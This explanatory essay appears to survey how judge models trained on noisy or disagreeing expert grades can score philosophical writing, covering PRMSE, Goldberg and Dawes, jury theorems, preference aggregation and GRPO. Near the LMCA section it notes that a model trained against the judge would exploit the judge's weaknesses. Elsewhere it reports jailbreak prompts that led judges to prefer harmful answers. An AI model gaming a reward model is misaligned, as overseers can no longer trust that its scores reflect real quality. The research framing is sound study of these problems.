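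Suppose that the squared difference between two graders' marks for the same essay averages 72. Both graders' errors contribute to this, so the error variance is 36 for one grader and 18 for the average of two. If the judge's scores have a mean squared difference of 27 from the two-grader averages, the graders' errors account for 18 of it and the judge's errors for the other 9. If the two-grader averages have a variance of 54, the true scores have a variance of 54 − 18, or 36. PRMSE is therefore 1 − 9/36, or 0.75. R², which uses the two-grader averages in place of the true scores, is 1 − 27/54, or 0.5.

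Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They compared the same scoring system with pairs of raters from different groups, in which the average correlation between raters ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The system's correlation with the average of two raters varied from 0.69 to 0.86, and its R² from 0.43 to 0.71. Its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80.

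They also tried the common remedy of subtracting the human-machine correlation from the correlation between two humans. When different systems were evaluated against different raters, this method ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones, while PRMSE ranked the groups of systems correctly.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) applies PRMSE to language models that grade school work, and suggests comparing a model's PRMSE with that of a second human grader. This standard can be easy to meet when the second grader is unreliable. A grader with a reliability of 0.5 has a PRMSE of 0, because the grader's errors vary as much as the true scores do. Casabianca and colleagues, at the testing organisation ETS, noted in 2023 that no threshold for a sufficient PRMSE was widely accepted.

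The statistic also needs a lot of data. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 texts with two independent grades, or perhaps 500 if the graders' correlation is above 0.65. With only 100 such texts and unreliable graders, some estimates were around 1.6, although the true value can't exceed 1. The texts with two grades must be a random sample, and different graders should mark different texts so that one person's habits don't affect every label. In LMCA, at most 679 critiques have a second rating, and one person supplied most of the ratings.

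PRMSE can't detect a bias that all the graders share, because it estimates grader error from the differences between their scores. If all the graders came from the one school in the invented example, the calculation would treat the school's preferences as part of the true score. A judge that gave the actual true scores would then have a PRMSE of 0.75, lower than the PRMSE of 1 for a judge that had learned the school's preferences.

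## How a judge model can be more reliable than each expert it learned from

A judge model trained on grades that contain errors can still give scores that are closer to the true scores than those grades were. Psychologists found a similar effect long before language models existed, when simple formulas that imitated clinicians made better predictions than the clinicians.

### How errors cancel in training

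Suppose an expert grades hundreds of essays, many of which draw a stronger conclusion than their premises support. The expert deducts 10 points for this fault on an ordinary day, 4 on a generous day and 16 on a bad one. The essays don't show which kind of day it was, so a model that sees only the text can't predict the variation. Training typically penalises the squared gap between the model's score and the expert's grade. If the three kinds of day are equally common, a model that always deducts 10 has an average penalty of 24, and one that always deducts 4 has an average penalty of 60. The model therefore learns to deduct 10, the expert's average. It then deducts 10 from every new essay with the fault, while the expert's deductions still vary from day to day.

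No essay needs more than one grade for this to work, because the errors cancel across essays that have something in common. But there must be enough essays. In the first section's example, the true scores and one expert's errors both have a variance of 36. Suppose a model scores essays by a weighted sum of ten features, and the best possible weights would capture 80% of the variance in true scores. The features miss the other 20%, so the model has an error variance of at least 7.2. Estimating the weights from noisy grades adds about

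43.2 × 10 / (number of essays − 11)

where 43.2 is the variance of the expert's errors plus the 7.2 that the features miss.

| Essays graded for training | Model's error variance | One expert's error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | 36 |
| 50 | 18 | 36 |
| 500 | 8 | 36 |

Trained on 20 essays, the model learns too many of the expert's errors as if they were rules, and it does worse than the expert. Trained on 500, its scores correlate at about 0.88 with the true scores, compared with 0.71 for the expert's own grades.

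This calculation treats all of the expert's errors as random. Stable preferences don't average out, because the model can predict them from the text and so learns them. In the earlier example with schools of philosophy, a model that learned all of one expert's settled opinions had a correlation of 0.80 with the true scores, only slightly above the expert's own 0.76. Training on one expert's grades removes only the variation in that expert's grading from one occasion to another, so how much a judge model can improve on its labels depends largely on how many experts supplied them and how many schools those experts came from.

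### Models of clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the idea with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. The patients already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses. For each psychologist, he calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to choose the weights.

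86% of the formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The gain was small, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists, but it largely held for new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the other half, 86% of the formulas were still more accurate. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, 72% were.

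An equation from earlier research on judgement shows where the gain comes from:

psychologist's accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

formula's accuracy = G × E

E measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and S measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums. C measures whether the psychologist's departures from the second sum reflect real insight, such as noticing a combination of scores that helps predict the diagnosis.

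The averages for the 29 psychologists were G = 0.68, E = 0.46, S = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The typical formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by S reduces this to 0.24 for the typical psychologist, and the insight term adds back about 0.05. The formula loses that insight but gains slightly more from being consistent. A grader who often noticed things that the model could not represent would be better than the model.

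Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to that average did no better (0.33), because averaging had already removed most of the random error. But averaging requires every psychologist to rate every patient, whereas a formula can rate new patients without them.

### Random weights do as well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes at first shared Goldberg's explanation that a formula captures an expert's valid principles and leaves out the lapses. Dawes retracted it in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong". A research assistant had built 10,000 formulas for each prediction task, choosing the weights at random but making every score count in the right direction. The table gives average correlations with the real outcomes, as Dawes later reported them in *The Robust Beauty of Improper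 Linear Models in Decision Making*.

| What the judges predicted | Judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
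| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random formulas did about as well as those that imitated the judges, and equal weights always did better. Precise weights matter little because different weighted sums tend to give similar results. If X and Y are unrelated and vary equally, X + 2Y has a correlation of 0.80 with 2X + Y. So the success of the imitations shows the value of applying a sensible rule consistently, but is only weak evidence that they captured anything subtle about the judges' expertise. In hiring, Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found that random weights, applied consistently, reliably outperformed expert judgement in three datasets covering 847 people.

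Dawes thinks experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy, and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did. Similarly, experts could score an essay on each criterion separately, and a fixed rule could combine their scores into an overall grade.

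Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and formulas imitating them classified 72% correctly. But this result depended on how the researchers had prepared the information. When Goldberg rescaled some very lopsided financial ratios before fitting the formulas, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the loan officers they imitated.

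Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. The average correlation with the real outcome was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for formulas imitating them. The final 2008 review covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. The figure of 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because it comes from multiplying G by E rather than from testing the formulas on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also objects that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and other artefacts.

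The formulas had a smaller advantage in tasks where judges were more experienced or had to work out the relevant information for themselves. Both conditions hold when a philosopher grades an essay. A clinician in Goldberg's study received 11 numbers, but a judge model reading an essay has to assess for itself how plausible a premise is before it can combine that assessment with anything else. Combining assessments consistently doesn't remove the errors in them.

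Philosophy also lacks the known outcomes that these studies relied on. Goldberg could show that a formula was more accurate than a clinician because he had the patients' diagnoses. If a judge model and a philosopher disagree about whether an objection refutes dualism, no later event will settle who was right. Researchers can still check which of the two is closer to the average judgement of many other philosophers, but that measures only agreement with those philosophers.

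### When a group beats its members

A judge trained on grades from many experts is in some ways like a jury, which can be more accurate than its members. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that when a group votes between a right and a wrong answer, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group, provided that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. If each has a 40% chance, those figures fall to 35% and 32%, so enlarging the group makes it less accurate.

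Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, use this theorem to argue that open review by many readers would sort papers better than review by the one to three referees a journal typically consults. They assume that reviewers are competent and roughly share a standard of quality for each kind of paper. Without both assumptions, they argue, nobody would have reason to trust journal referees either. They also prove a version for numerical scores, in which averaging over more reviewers reduces random error.

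Another of their theorems covers cases where reviewers value different things. It represents each paper by its features, such as how widely it generalises its results, and treats quality as the height of a landscape over all possible combinations of features. Each reviewer sees this landscape shifted in some direction. If the shifts average to zero, the centre of the reviewers' averaged landscape approaches the true centre as the number of reviewers grows.

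But the scores can be badly wrong even when the centre is right. Suppose the ideal amount of formal logic in a paper is 5 on some scale, and quality falls steadily from 10 at that point to 0 at 3 and 7. Half the reviewers think the ideal is 3 and half think it is 7, and their scores fall at the same rate around those points. Their biases cancel, but a paper at 5 gets 0 from everyone, while a paper at 7 gets 10 from half and 0 from the rest, for an average of 5. A judge model trained on these scores would learn to prefer the worse paper. Arvan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing centres is crude and works best for smooth landscapes with a single peak.

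One objection to open review is that referees chosen by an editor may be more competent than readers at large. Arvan and colleagues reply that referees agree too little to be very accurate. They cite a study in which researchers resubmitted 12 published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them. Nine went unrecognised, and the journals rejected eight of those, in many cases for "serious methodological flaws". But this reply also weakens the case for open review, because combining the judgements of reviewers who are barely better than chance adds little accuracy. If each reviewer is right 51% of the time, a majority of five is right only 52% of the time.

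Their other reply is to give better graders more weight. Suppose one grader's errors have a variance of 36 and another's 144. A plain average of their grades has an error variance of 45, worse than the first grader alone. Giving the first grader 80% of the weight and the second 20% lowers it to 28.8. With the right weights, even a poor grader helps a little, if the errors are independent and average to zero. But to choose the weights, a developer has to know how accurate each grader is, and in philosophy the usual evidence for that is agreement with other graders.

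Graders who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods, so their errors aren't always independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Suppose that 80% of essays are straightforward for graders with a certain training, who each judge them correctly 75% of the time. The other 20% mislead these graders, who each judge them correctly only 25% of the time. One grader is then right about 65% of the time overall, a majority of three about 71%, and the majority of an enormous panel 80%, because it gets the straightforward essays right and the misleading ones wrong. A judge model that learned what most of these graders would say would also be right 80% of the time, better than any of them, but it would repeat their shared mistakes on every misleading essay.

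Arvan and colleagues expect academics to argue with one another rather than follow the crowd. They cite studies in which researchers forecast whether published experiments would replicate. Prediction markets, where the forecasters could see what others thought, tended to do at least as well as private surveys. Unlike those forecasters, a philosopher who grades essays for a developer has no result to check the grades against and can't profit from correcting a popular mistake.

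The strongest challenge concerns original work. In *Crowd-sourced peer review*, Muller (2025) models established researchers as favouring papers consistent with their own. As the number of reviewers grows, the probability that a revolutionary paper gets published falls towards zero. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of supporting such a paper, for example, a majority of 25 independent reviewers will support it only about 15% of the time. Reviewers who are competent about papers in general could still fail on this kind, which perhaps matters most. For the same reason, a judge model could be more reliable than any of its graders on ordinary essays but less reliable than the best of them on an unfamiliar argument.

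Real panels are also small. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers*, consider the theorem's result for very large groups irrelevant to peer review in practice. A judge model can still learn from a large number of grades because it pools them across many texts, each of which may have had only one grader. This helps with faults that recur across the texts, but much less with an essay whose merits are unlike anything in the training set.

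### A judge trained on one expert's ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from 2026, describes an attempt to train a judge on LMCA, the dataset of rated philosophical critiques. The researchers asked the language model Qwen 3.6-27B to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. They then averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gives 20% to 3, 50% to 4 and 30% to 5, for example, the rating is 4.1. The same text always receives the same rating this way, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a different verdict each time.

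This shortcut made the untrained model only slightly less accurate. Its ranking error was 0.108 with the shortcut and 0.100 when it reasoned at length and the researchers averaged three attempts. Random guessing had a ranking error of 0.173 in the original LMCA paper.

LMCA contains few written explanations from its experts, so the researchers trained the model directly on the ratings. The target for each critique was a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, with some probability on neighbouring digits. If the expert's rating corresponded to a 6, training penalised the model slightly for answering 5 or 7 and heavily for answering 1. The researchers chose this target partly because the expert's ratings are uncertain. It also prevents the model from predicting a middling rating by putting half of its probability at each end of the scale.

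The researchers split the dataset into training and test critiques in five different ways. After three passes through the training material, the model ranked the test critiques better than it had before training in all five splits. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers trained for longer on one split and also tested the model on Mandarin translations of the critiques.

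| Ranking error on one split | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer training run used only 262 critiques, and the shorter one used 343. Because there were so few examples, the researchers think the model already had much of the ability to judge arguments and that training mainly brought it out. If so, errors in the labels had less chance to do harm than if the model had been learning from scratch.

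The simple account, in which errors cancel out, doesn't fully explain the result. After 12 passes, the model fitted its training ratings almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, up from 0.20 after three. If the labels are only about 0.72 reliable, as the earlier estimate for LMCA implies, a fit that close must include many of the expert's slips. A language model can memorise 262 separate slips, which a formula with 11 weights can't do. Memorising them evidently didn't make its ratings of new critiques worse, since the test error kept falling. But this follow-up covers a single split, and a larger share of bad labels might do more harm.

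Much of the improvement was on very weak critiques. The share of model-written ones that the judge model scored at 0.9 or more fell from 29% to none. Before training, it had given these critiques an average of 0.72. It may have been responding to fluent, confident prose, or LMCA's creators may have selected critiques in a way that favoured ones judge models overrate.

The trained model kept its advantage when the critiques were reworded, and both versions of the model gave almost the same ratings to a critique and its rewording. The Mandarin results were less clear. After three training passes, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. The longer run suggests that this was because the researchers had stopped training too early, but they checked this on only one split.

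All these results measure agreement with one expert, whose ratings were the source of both the lessons and the test. A falling error could therefore mean that the model had become better at judging arguments, that it had learned the expert's preferences, or both. The experiment doesn't show that the model judges philosophy better than the expert does, or how well it would work as a source of rewards. The researchers want to try using it for rewards next, but they expect that a model trained against it would find many ways to exploit its weaknesses.

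For a fairer comparison, researchers could train the judge on one expert's ratings, then see whether the judge or that expert came closer to the average of several other philosophers' independent ratings of new critiques. They could make a small first attempt with LMCA's 52 jointly rated critiques if they kept those critiques out of the training set, used the ratings from before the discussions, and left the training expert's own ratings out of the average.

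## What a judge model learns when experts disagree on principle

Training largely cancels out graders' random errors, but a judge model still learns their convictions. On a contested question, competent experts hold opposed views and share no method for settling the disagreement, so what the judge model rewards depends on how the developer combines their labels.

### Two schools and three essays

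Suppose students write about whether it is ever right to lie to save a life. Half of the graders are consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and half are Kantians, who think some duties hold whatever the results. One essay defends consequentialism, one defends the Kantian view, and one surveys both competently without choosing. The graders try not to grade essays on their conclusions, but each group finds the other's premises implausible and marks down arguments that rely on them.

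| Essay | Mark from consequentialists | Mark from Kantians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Kantian | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Survey | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The survey has the highest average, so a model trained on these averages would learn to write surveys. That could be a reasonable compromise, because everyone thinks the survey is decent, though neither school thinks it is the best essay.

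Hiring more graders makes the averages of 60, 60 and 65 more certain, but the schools remain 40 points apart on two of the essays.

The result also depends on each school's share of the graders. If 60% are consequentialists, the survey still comes first, with 65 points to the consequentialist essay's 64. If 65% are, the consequentialist essay wins by 66 to 65. A developer who recruits mainly from one department could easily shift the balance that much without noticing.

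### What preference labels do to the minority

Many developers collect comparisons instead of marks and fit a judge model to them with the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved what this does when graders differ in ways the model can't see. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't among the model's inputs. A grader's philosophical school is usually hidden context, because developers normally pool the comparisons without recording who made them.

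They showed that the model ranks texts by their Borda count. In an election with this voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below. For texts, the Borda count is the average probability that a grader prefers the text to another one, and

score of A > score of B exactly when Borda count of A > Borda count of B

This follows because fitting the formula matches each text's predicted wins to its actual wins. If every pair comes up equally often, a text's rank depends only on its total wins, regardless of which texts it beat. The proof assumes a model that can give each text any score, and unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs.

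The table applies this to the three essays when 60% of the graders are consequentialists. The last column adds a duller survey, which every grader scores at 50.

| Essay | Average mark | Comparisons won, three essays | Comparisons won, four essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 64 | 60% | 60% |
| Survey | 65 | 50% | 67% |
| Kantian | 56 | 40% | 40% |
| Dull survey | 50 | not included | 33% |

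With three essays, comparisons favour the consequentialist essay, although the survey has a higher average mark. When there are two schools and only three essays, an essay that neither school ranks first can at best tie for first place under the Borda count. With four essays it can win outright, and here the better survey does so because it beats the dull one every time.

The consequentialist essay still beats each of the other three in 60% of comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the field, points out that preference training inherits a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that would win every head-to-head vote. In the example, the fitted scores imply that the better survey would beat the consequentialist essay about 55% of the time, but it loses 60% of the time.

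Adding the dull survey changed the winner, even though nobody would have chosen the survey itself. A judge model's preferences can therefore depend on which other texts the developer happened to include. This is a bigger problem than in elections, which have a fixed list of candidates, because a language model can produce endless answers and those change as it trains.

Graders can also exploit the Borda count. If all the consequentialists pretended to prefer the dull survey to the better one, the better survey would win only 47% of its comparisons, and their favourite essay would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

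None of this matters much if the graders differ only through random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that preference learning ranks texts by their average score if the graders' deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every text, provided the distribution is not too unusual. Ordinary grading mistakes roughly meet these conditions, but disagreements between philosophical schools don't, because members of different schools disagree strongly about essays that take a side and hardly at all about surveys.

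In such cases, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average score, however many comparisons it has. Suppose the consequentialists gave the better survey 55 instead of 65. Its average would fall to 59, leaving the consequentialist essay with the highest average, but no grader's ranking of the four essays would change. The judge model would be trained on the same comparisons, so it would not change either.

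Comparisons don't record how strongly each grader prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Preference learning would teach the chatbot to leave the grant out, although the information helps poorer students far more than it bothers the others. Average scores would reflect the strength of each preference, but they would also give more influence to graders who mark in extremes. A philosophical school that gives its opponents' essays zero would have more influence than one that gives them 40.

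### A limit on how often experts can be right

Disagreement also limits how often the experts can be right. If the possible answers to a question exclude one another, at most one of them is true. If the most popular answer has a share p of the experts, then

share of experts who are right ≤ p

Across several questions, the experts' average accuracy can't exceed the average share who gave the most common answer to each question. This limit holds however able the experts are, even if nobody ever finds out which answer is true.

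In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 1,785 philosophers answered at least 50 questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports how many accepted or leaned towards each answer. One question was about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Another question was whether we have free will. Compatibilists think we do, even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Libertarians also think we have free will, but that we couldn't have it if earlier causes determined everything we do.

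| Question | Answers | Limit for everyone who answered | Limit for those who chose a listed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39.0%, one box 31.2%, other 30.2% | 39% | 56% |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59.2%, libertarianism 18.8%, no free will 11.2%, other 11.4% | 59% | 66% |

These figures are upper limits, and the true figures could be lower. For example, if we have no free will, only about 11% of the philosophers were right. "Other" includes people who were undecided or thought the question unclear, so the last column is a fairer measure of those who took a side.

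The limit doesn't apply when answers are compatible. On normative ethics, the survey offered deontology (which includes Kantian ethics), consequentialism and virtue ethics. Virtue ethics was the most popular, with 37%, but 15% of respondents endorsed some combination of answers. If a combined theory is correct, philosophers who chose different answers could each be partly right.

The experts may also be right more often about which views are false than about which one is true. Grundmann notes in *Doubts about philosophy* that true negative beliefs may often make up for positive beliefs that are false. If compatibilism is true, for example, a libertarian is wrong about free will but still right to reject the view that we have none. In that case, about 66% of the philosophers who chose a listed answer chose correctly, but about 78% of their verdicts on the three views, taken separately, were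 correct.

The limit matters for grading only when a grade depends on the answer to the disputed question. Experts who disagree about Newcomb's problem can agree that an essay contradicts itself. But if a critique simply denies a position's central claim, such as the claim that you should take one box, the rater has to take a side, as Cooper and colleagues accept. If every philosopher with a view on the problem graded such critiques by that view, at most 56% of those philosophers would be right.

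### The sceptical argument and the replies

In *Scepticism about Philosophy* (2010), Jason Brennan argues from disagreement that philosophy is an unreliable way to find true answers to its own questions. He imagines an outsider who has no philosophical views and is equally keen to gain true beliefs and avoid false ones. If ten theories of consciousness each have the support of a tenth of philosophers, and one theory is true, studying philosophy seems to give the outsider about a 10% chance of ending up with the right one, so it would be better to stay agnostic.

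Brennan compares philosophers to thousands of people who board random flights hoping to reach São Paulo. A few hundred get there. The travellers can see where they have landed, but the philosophers who have found the truth look just like those who haven't.

A common reply is that equally capable people can reasonably hold opposed views, as Lee argues about referees. Brennan accepts this for the sake of argument. Philosophers could then keep their views, but the outsider asked for true beliefs, and a justified belief can be false. A developer who wants a judge model to recognise correct answers has much the same problem.

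Brennan's argument is weakest where it moves from the whole profession to the individual. Brennan assumes that the outsider will pick a theory at random or in proportion to its popularity, and admits to having no good account of how people come to their views. Brennan also allows that someone could reasonably expect to do better after reading every philosophy book, with an exceptional memory, a far higher IQ than other philosophers, and more thoughtfulness and less bias than Kant or Hume. A language model may come closer than any person to having read everything. But it would also need far better judgement than ordinary philosophers, and agreeing with them isn't evidence of that.

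Grundmann attacks the same step. If a basketball team scores with half of its throws, it doesn't follow that each player does, because one may be excellent and another terrible. Even if the players are equally good, their methods may not be. Grundmann imagines two philosophers who disagree about all six problems in their field and use two methods between them:

| | Problems 1–3 | Problems 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
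| Philosopher 1 | Method A, right | Method B, wrong |
| Philosopher 2 | Method B, wrong | Method A, right |

Each philosopher gets half of the six problems right, but method A gives the right answer to all six. A judge model that learned method A from their work and always used it would therefore get all six right, exceeding the limit on the philosophers' average accuracy.

But a developer couldn't tell from the philosophers' answers alone which method the judge model should learn. If all six facts were reversed, method B would be the perfect one, and the philosophers could still have given the same answers.

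The blog post *Unreliable philosophy* (2012) replies to Brennan similarly. Some groups within philosophy agree much more than the profession as a whole, and one of them may be highly reliable because it starts from the right assumptions. The post accepts that there is no neutral way to identify that group, and advises philosophers to reason as well as they can from the views they already hold.

This may be good advice for a philosopher, who has to reason from some starting point. Grundmann likewise argues that philosophers can keep their views because they have no good reason to consider their opponents equally competent. A developer with no view on the question is in a different position. Grundmann accepts that an outside observer who knows only that two equally reliable sources disagree can't tell which to trust.

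### Ways to combine the labels

When experts' grades conflict, developers can average them, follow one expert or school, predict how widely grades will vary, or keep each group's grades separate.

Averaging makes the reward more repeatable. It also brings the reward closer to the true score if the panel's mix of schools roughly matches the profession's. But it loses each school's view of which work is best. In the example, the consequentialists and the Kantians could both explain why the survey is only second best, but training on the reward would lead the model to prefer it. The views of small schools are lost the most, because their members hardly affect the average.

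Training the judge model on one expert's judgements avoids this kind of compromise. The standards stay the same from one text to the next, and the developer needs fewer labels. If the expert is right where others are wrong, the judge model can be right too, whereas averaging would dilute the expert's judgement. LMCA largely takes this approach, with one main rater.

The obvious difficulty is choosing the expert. The abstract of *You Can't Trust a Philosopher* (2010) describes the temptation to dismiss an opponent by arguing that most philosophers are unreliable on the question, so the opponent probably is too. This argument also casts doubt on the philosopher who makes it. A developer who dismisses the rest of the profession as unreliable has to explain why the chosen expert is an exception.

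Choosing an expert also means accepting that person's views on many unrelated questions. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers' answers form some small clusters but no large groups of closely related views. Even ten answers chosen for how well they predicted the others explained only about 12% of the variation. This result depends on which questions the survey asked, but it suggests that a developer who hires a consequentialist for their ethics can't assume much about that person's views on Newcomb's problem. The two schools in the example are also a simplification, because philosophers who agree on one question often disagree on another.

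Instead of a single score, a judge model can predict how much the grades for a text will vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. One version gives each text an average and a standard deviation, and chooses them to make the observed comparisons as likely as possible:

chance that A beats B = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

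Here Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Comparisons contain some information about spread, even if nobody recorded the graders' schools. In the example, the consequentialist essay wins 60% of the time against both strong and weak opponents, which suggests that graders disagree about it. They seem to agree about the two surveys, since the better one always beats the dull one.

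Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some annotators had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the data given to the model didn't show which instruction each had followed. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the hidden conflict.

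The researchers then made the judge cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary judge trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25% of the time, while the better of two cautious judges did so 13% of the time. That judge was only slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers to harmless questions, at 66% instead of 68%. Predicting the spread did not help by itself, since without the cautious scoring the new judges preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary judge did.

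Caution makes sense when one serious objection should rule out an answer, but in philosophy it would let each school veto the other's best work. The consequentialist and Kantian essays would score near 40 and the survey 65, so a model trained on these scores would learn to avoid taking a position. A wide spread of scores also doesn't show whether the graders disagreed on principle or were careless.

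Keeping the groups' grades separate loses the least information. The judge model could predict that consequentialists would give an essay 80 and Kantians 40, and each prediction could be quite reliable. LMCA's published examples similarly list every rater's scores, which reveals splits that an average would hide, such as the one over forced ethnic mixing.

This requires more labels because each group needs enough graders of its own. The developer also has to decide what the groups are. If philosophers don't form large clusters, the groups may have to differ from question to question. Anyone who belongs to none of them, or to a group too small to measure, is left out.

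Reinforcement learning also needs a single number. The developer could give each group an explicit weight, which at least makes the choice visible, or could train only on comparisons that all the groups agree about. The second policy favours no school, but in the example it discards the labels for five of the six possible pairs, because the two schools agree only about the better survey and the dull one. The judge model would learn to recognise a good survey but learn nothing from the graders about what makes a good defence of a position.

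### Whether a reward can be right more often than its experts

A reward trained on experts' judgements can be more consistent than the experts themselves. With enough graders of varied views, it can also be closer to their shared judgement than any single grader is. Researchers can test both claims by collecting more labels.

A reward can also be right more often than the experts, as Grundmann's example shows, but more labels can't establish that it is. Suppose a judge model always sides with the philosophers who take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. It would agree with 56% of the philosophers who took a side in the survey, whereas two of those philosophers chosen at random would agree with each other only about 51% of the time. But the judge would be either always right or always wrong on this question, and its agreement with philosophers doesn't show which.

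We can't infer the correct answer from the size of the majority either, unless we already know something about how reliable philosophers are. In the survey, 418 chose two boxes and 334 chose one. Suppose we initially consider both answers equally likely, each philosopher has a 51% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority's lead of 84 then makes the odds about 29 to 1 in favour of two boxes, but if each philosopher has a 49% chance, the odds are about 29 to 1 against. Philosophers' errors are unlikely to be independent anyway. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that their results are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on it.

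Evidence that a judge is right has to come from somewhere other than the experts' verdicts. A logic checker can show that an argument is invalid even if most graders liked it. A judge model can also be tested on the many claims about what follows from what, which *Unreliable philosophy* argues philosophers are good at discovering even when they disagree about the premises. For example, a developer could check whether the model recognises that a certain view of rational choice commits its defenders to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This would not settle whether that view is correct.

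## What unreliable rewards do to the model being trained

*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), concludes that when a judge model supplies rewards, the harm from its errors depends less on how often it makes them than on whether the model being trained can learn to write answers that trigger them.

### Errors that slow training down

Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average:

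change to the model = average of (answer's reward − group's average reward) × (change that makes the answer more likely)

Suppose each reward is the answer's true score plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the text. The expected direction of training is then the same as with true scores, but individual steps are less accurate. If two essays have true scores of 70 and 60 and the errors have a standard deviation of 6, the worse essay gets the higher reward about 12% of the time. Over many such pairs, the average gap is still 10 points. If the errors vary as much as the true scores within a group, roughly twice as many answers are needed to estimate the direction equally precisely. GRPO usually divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which noise widens, so each step also gets smaller.

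Errors in a pass/fail reward can't average zero, because a good answer can only receive too little and a bad one too much. But random errors can still preserve the ranking, since

average reward for good answers − average reward for bad answers = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate

A judge's false negative rate is the share of good answers it fails, and its false positive rate is the share of bad answers it passes. A judge that fails 30% of good answers and passes 20% of bad ones gives good answers an average reward of 0.7 and bad ones 0.2. If it passed 70% of bad answers, the rewards would contain no information about which answers are good, and if it passed 80%, training would favour bad answers.

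In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out what this means for GRPO. If p is the probability that the model gives a bad answer, J is the difference above and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then

rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

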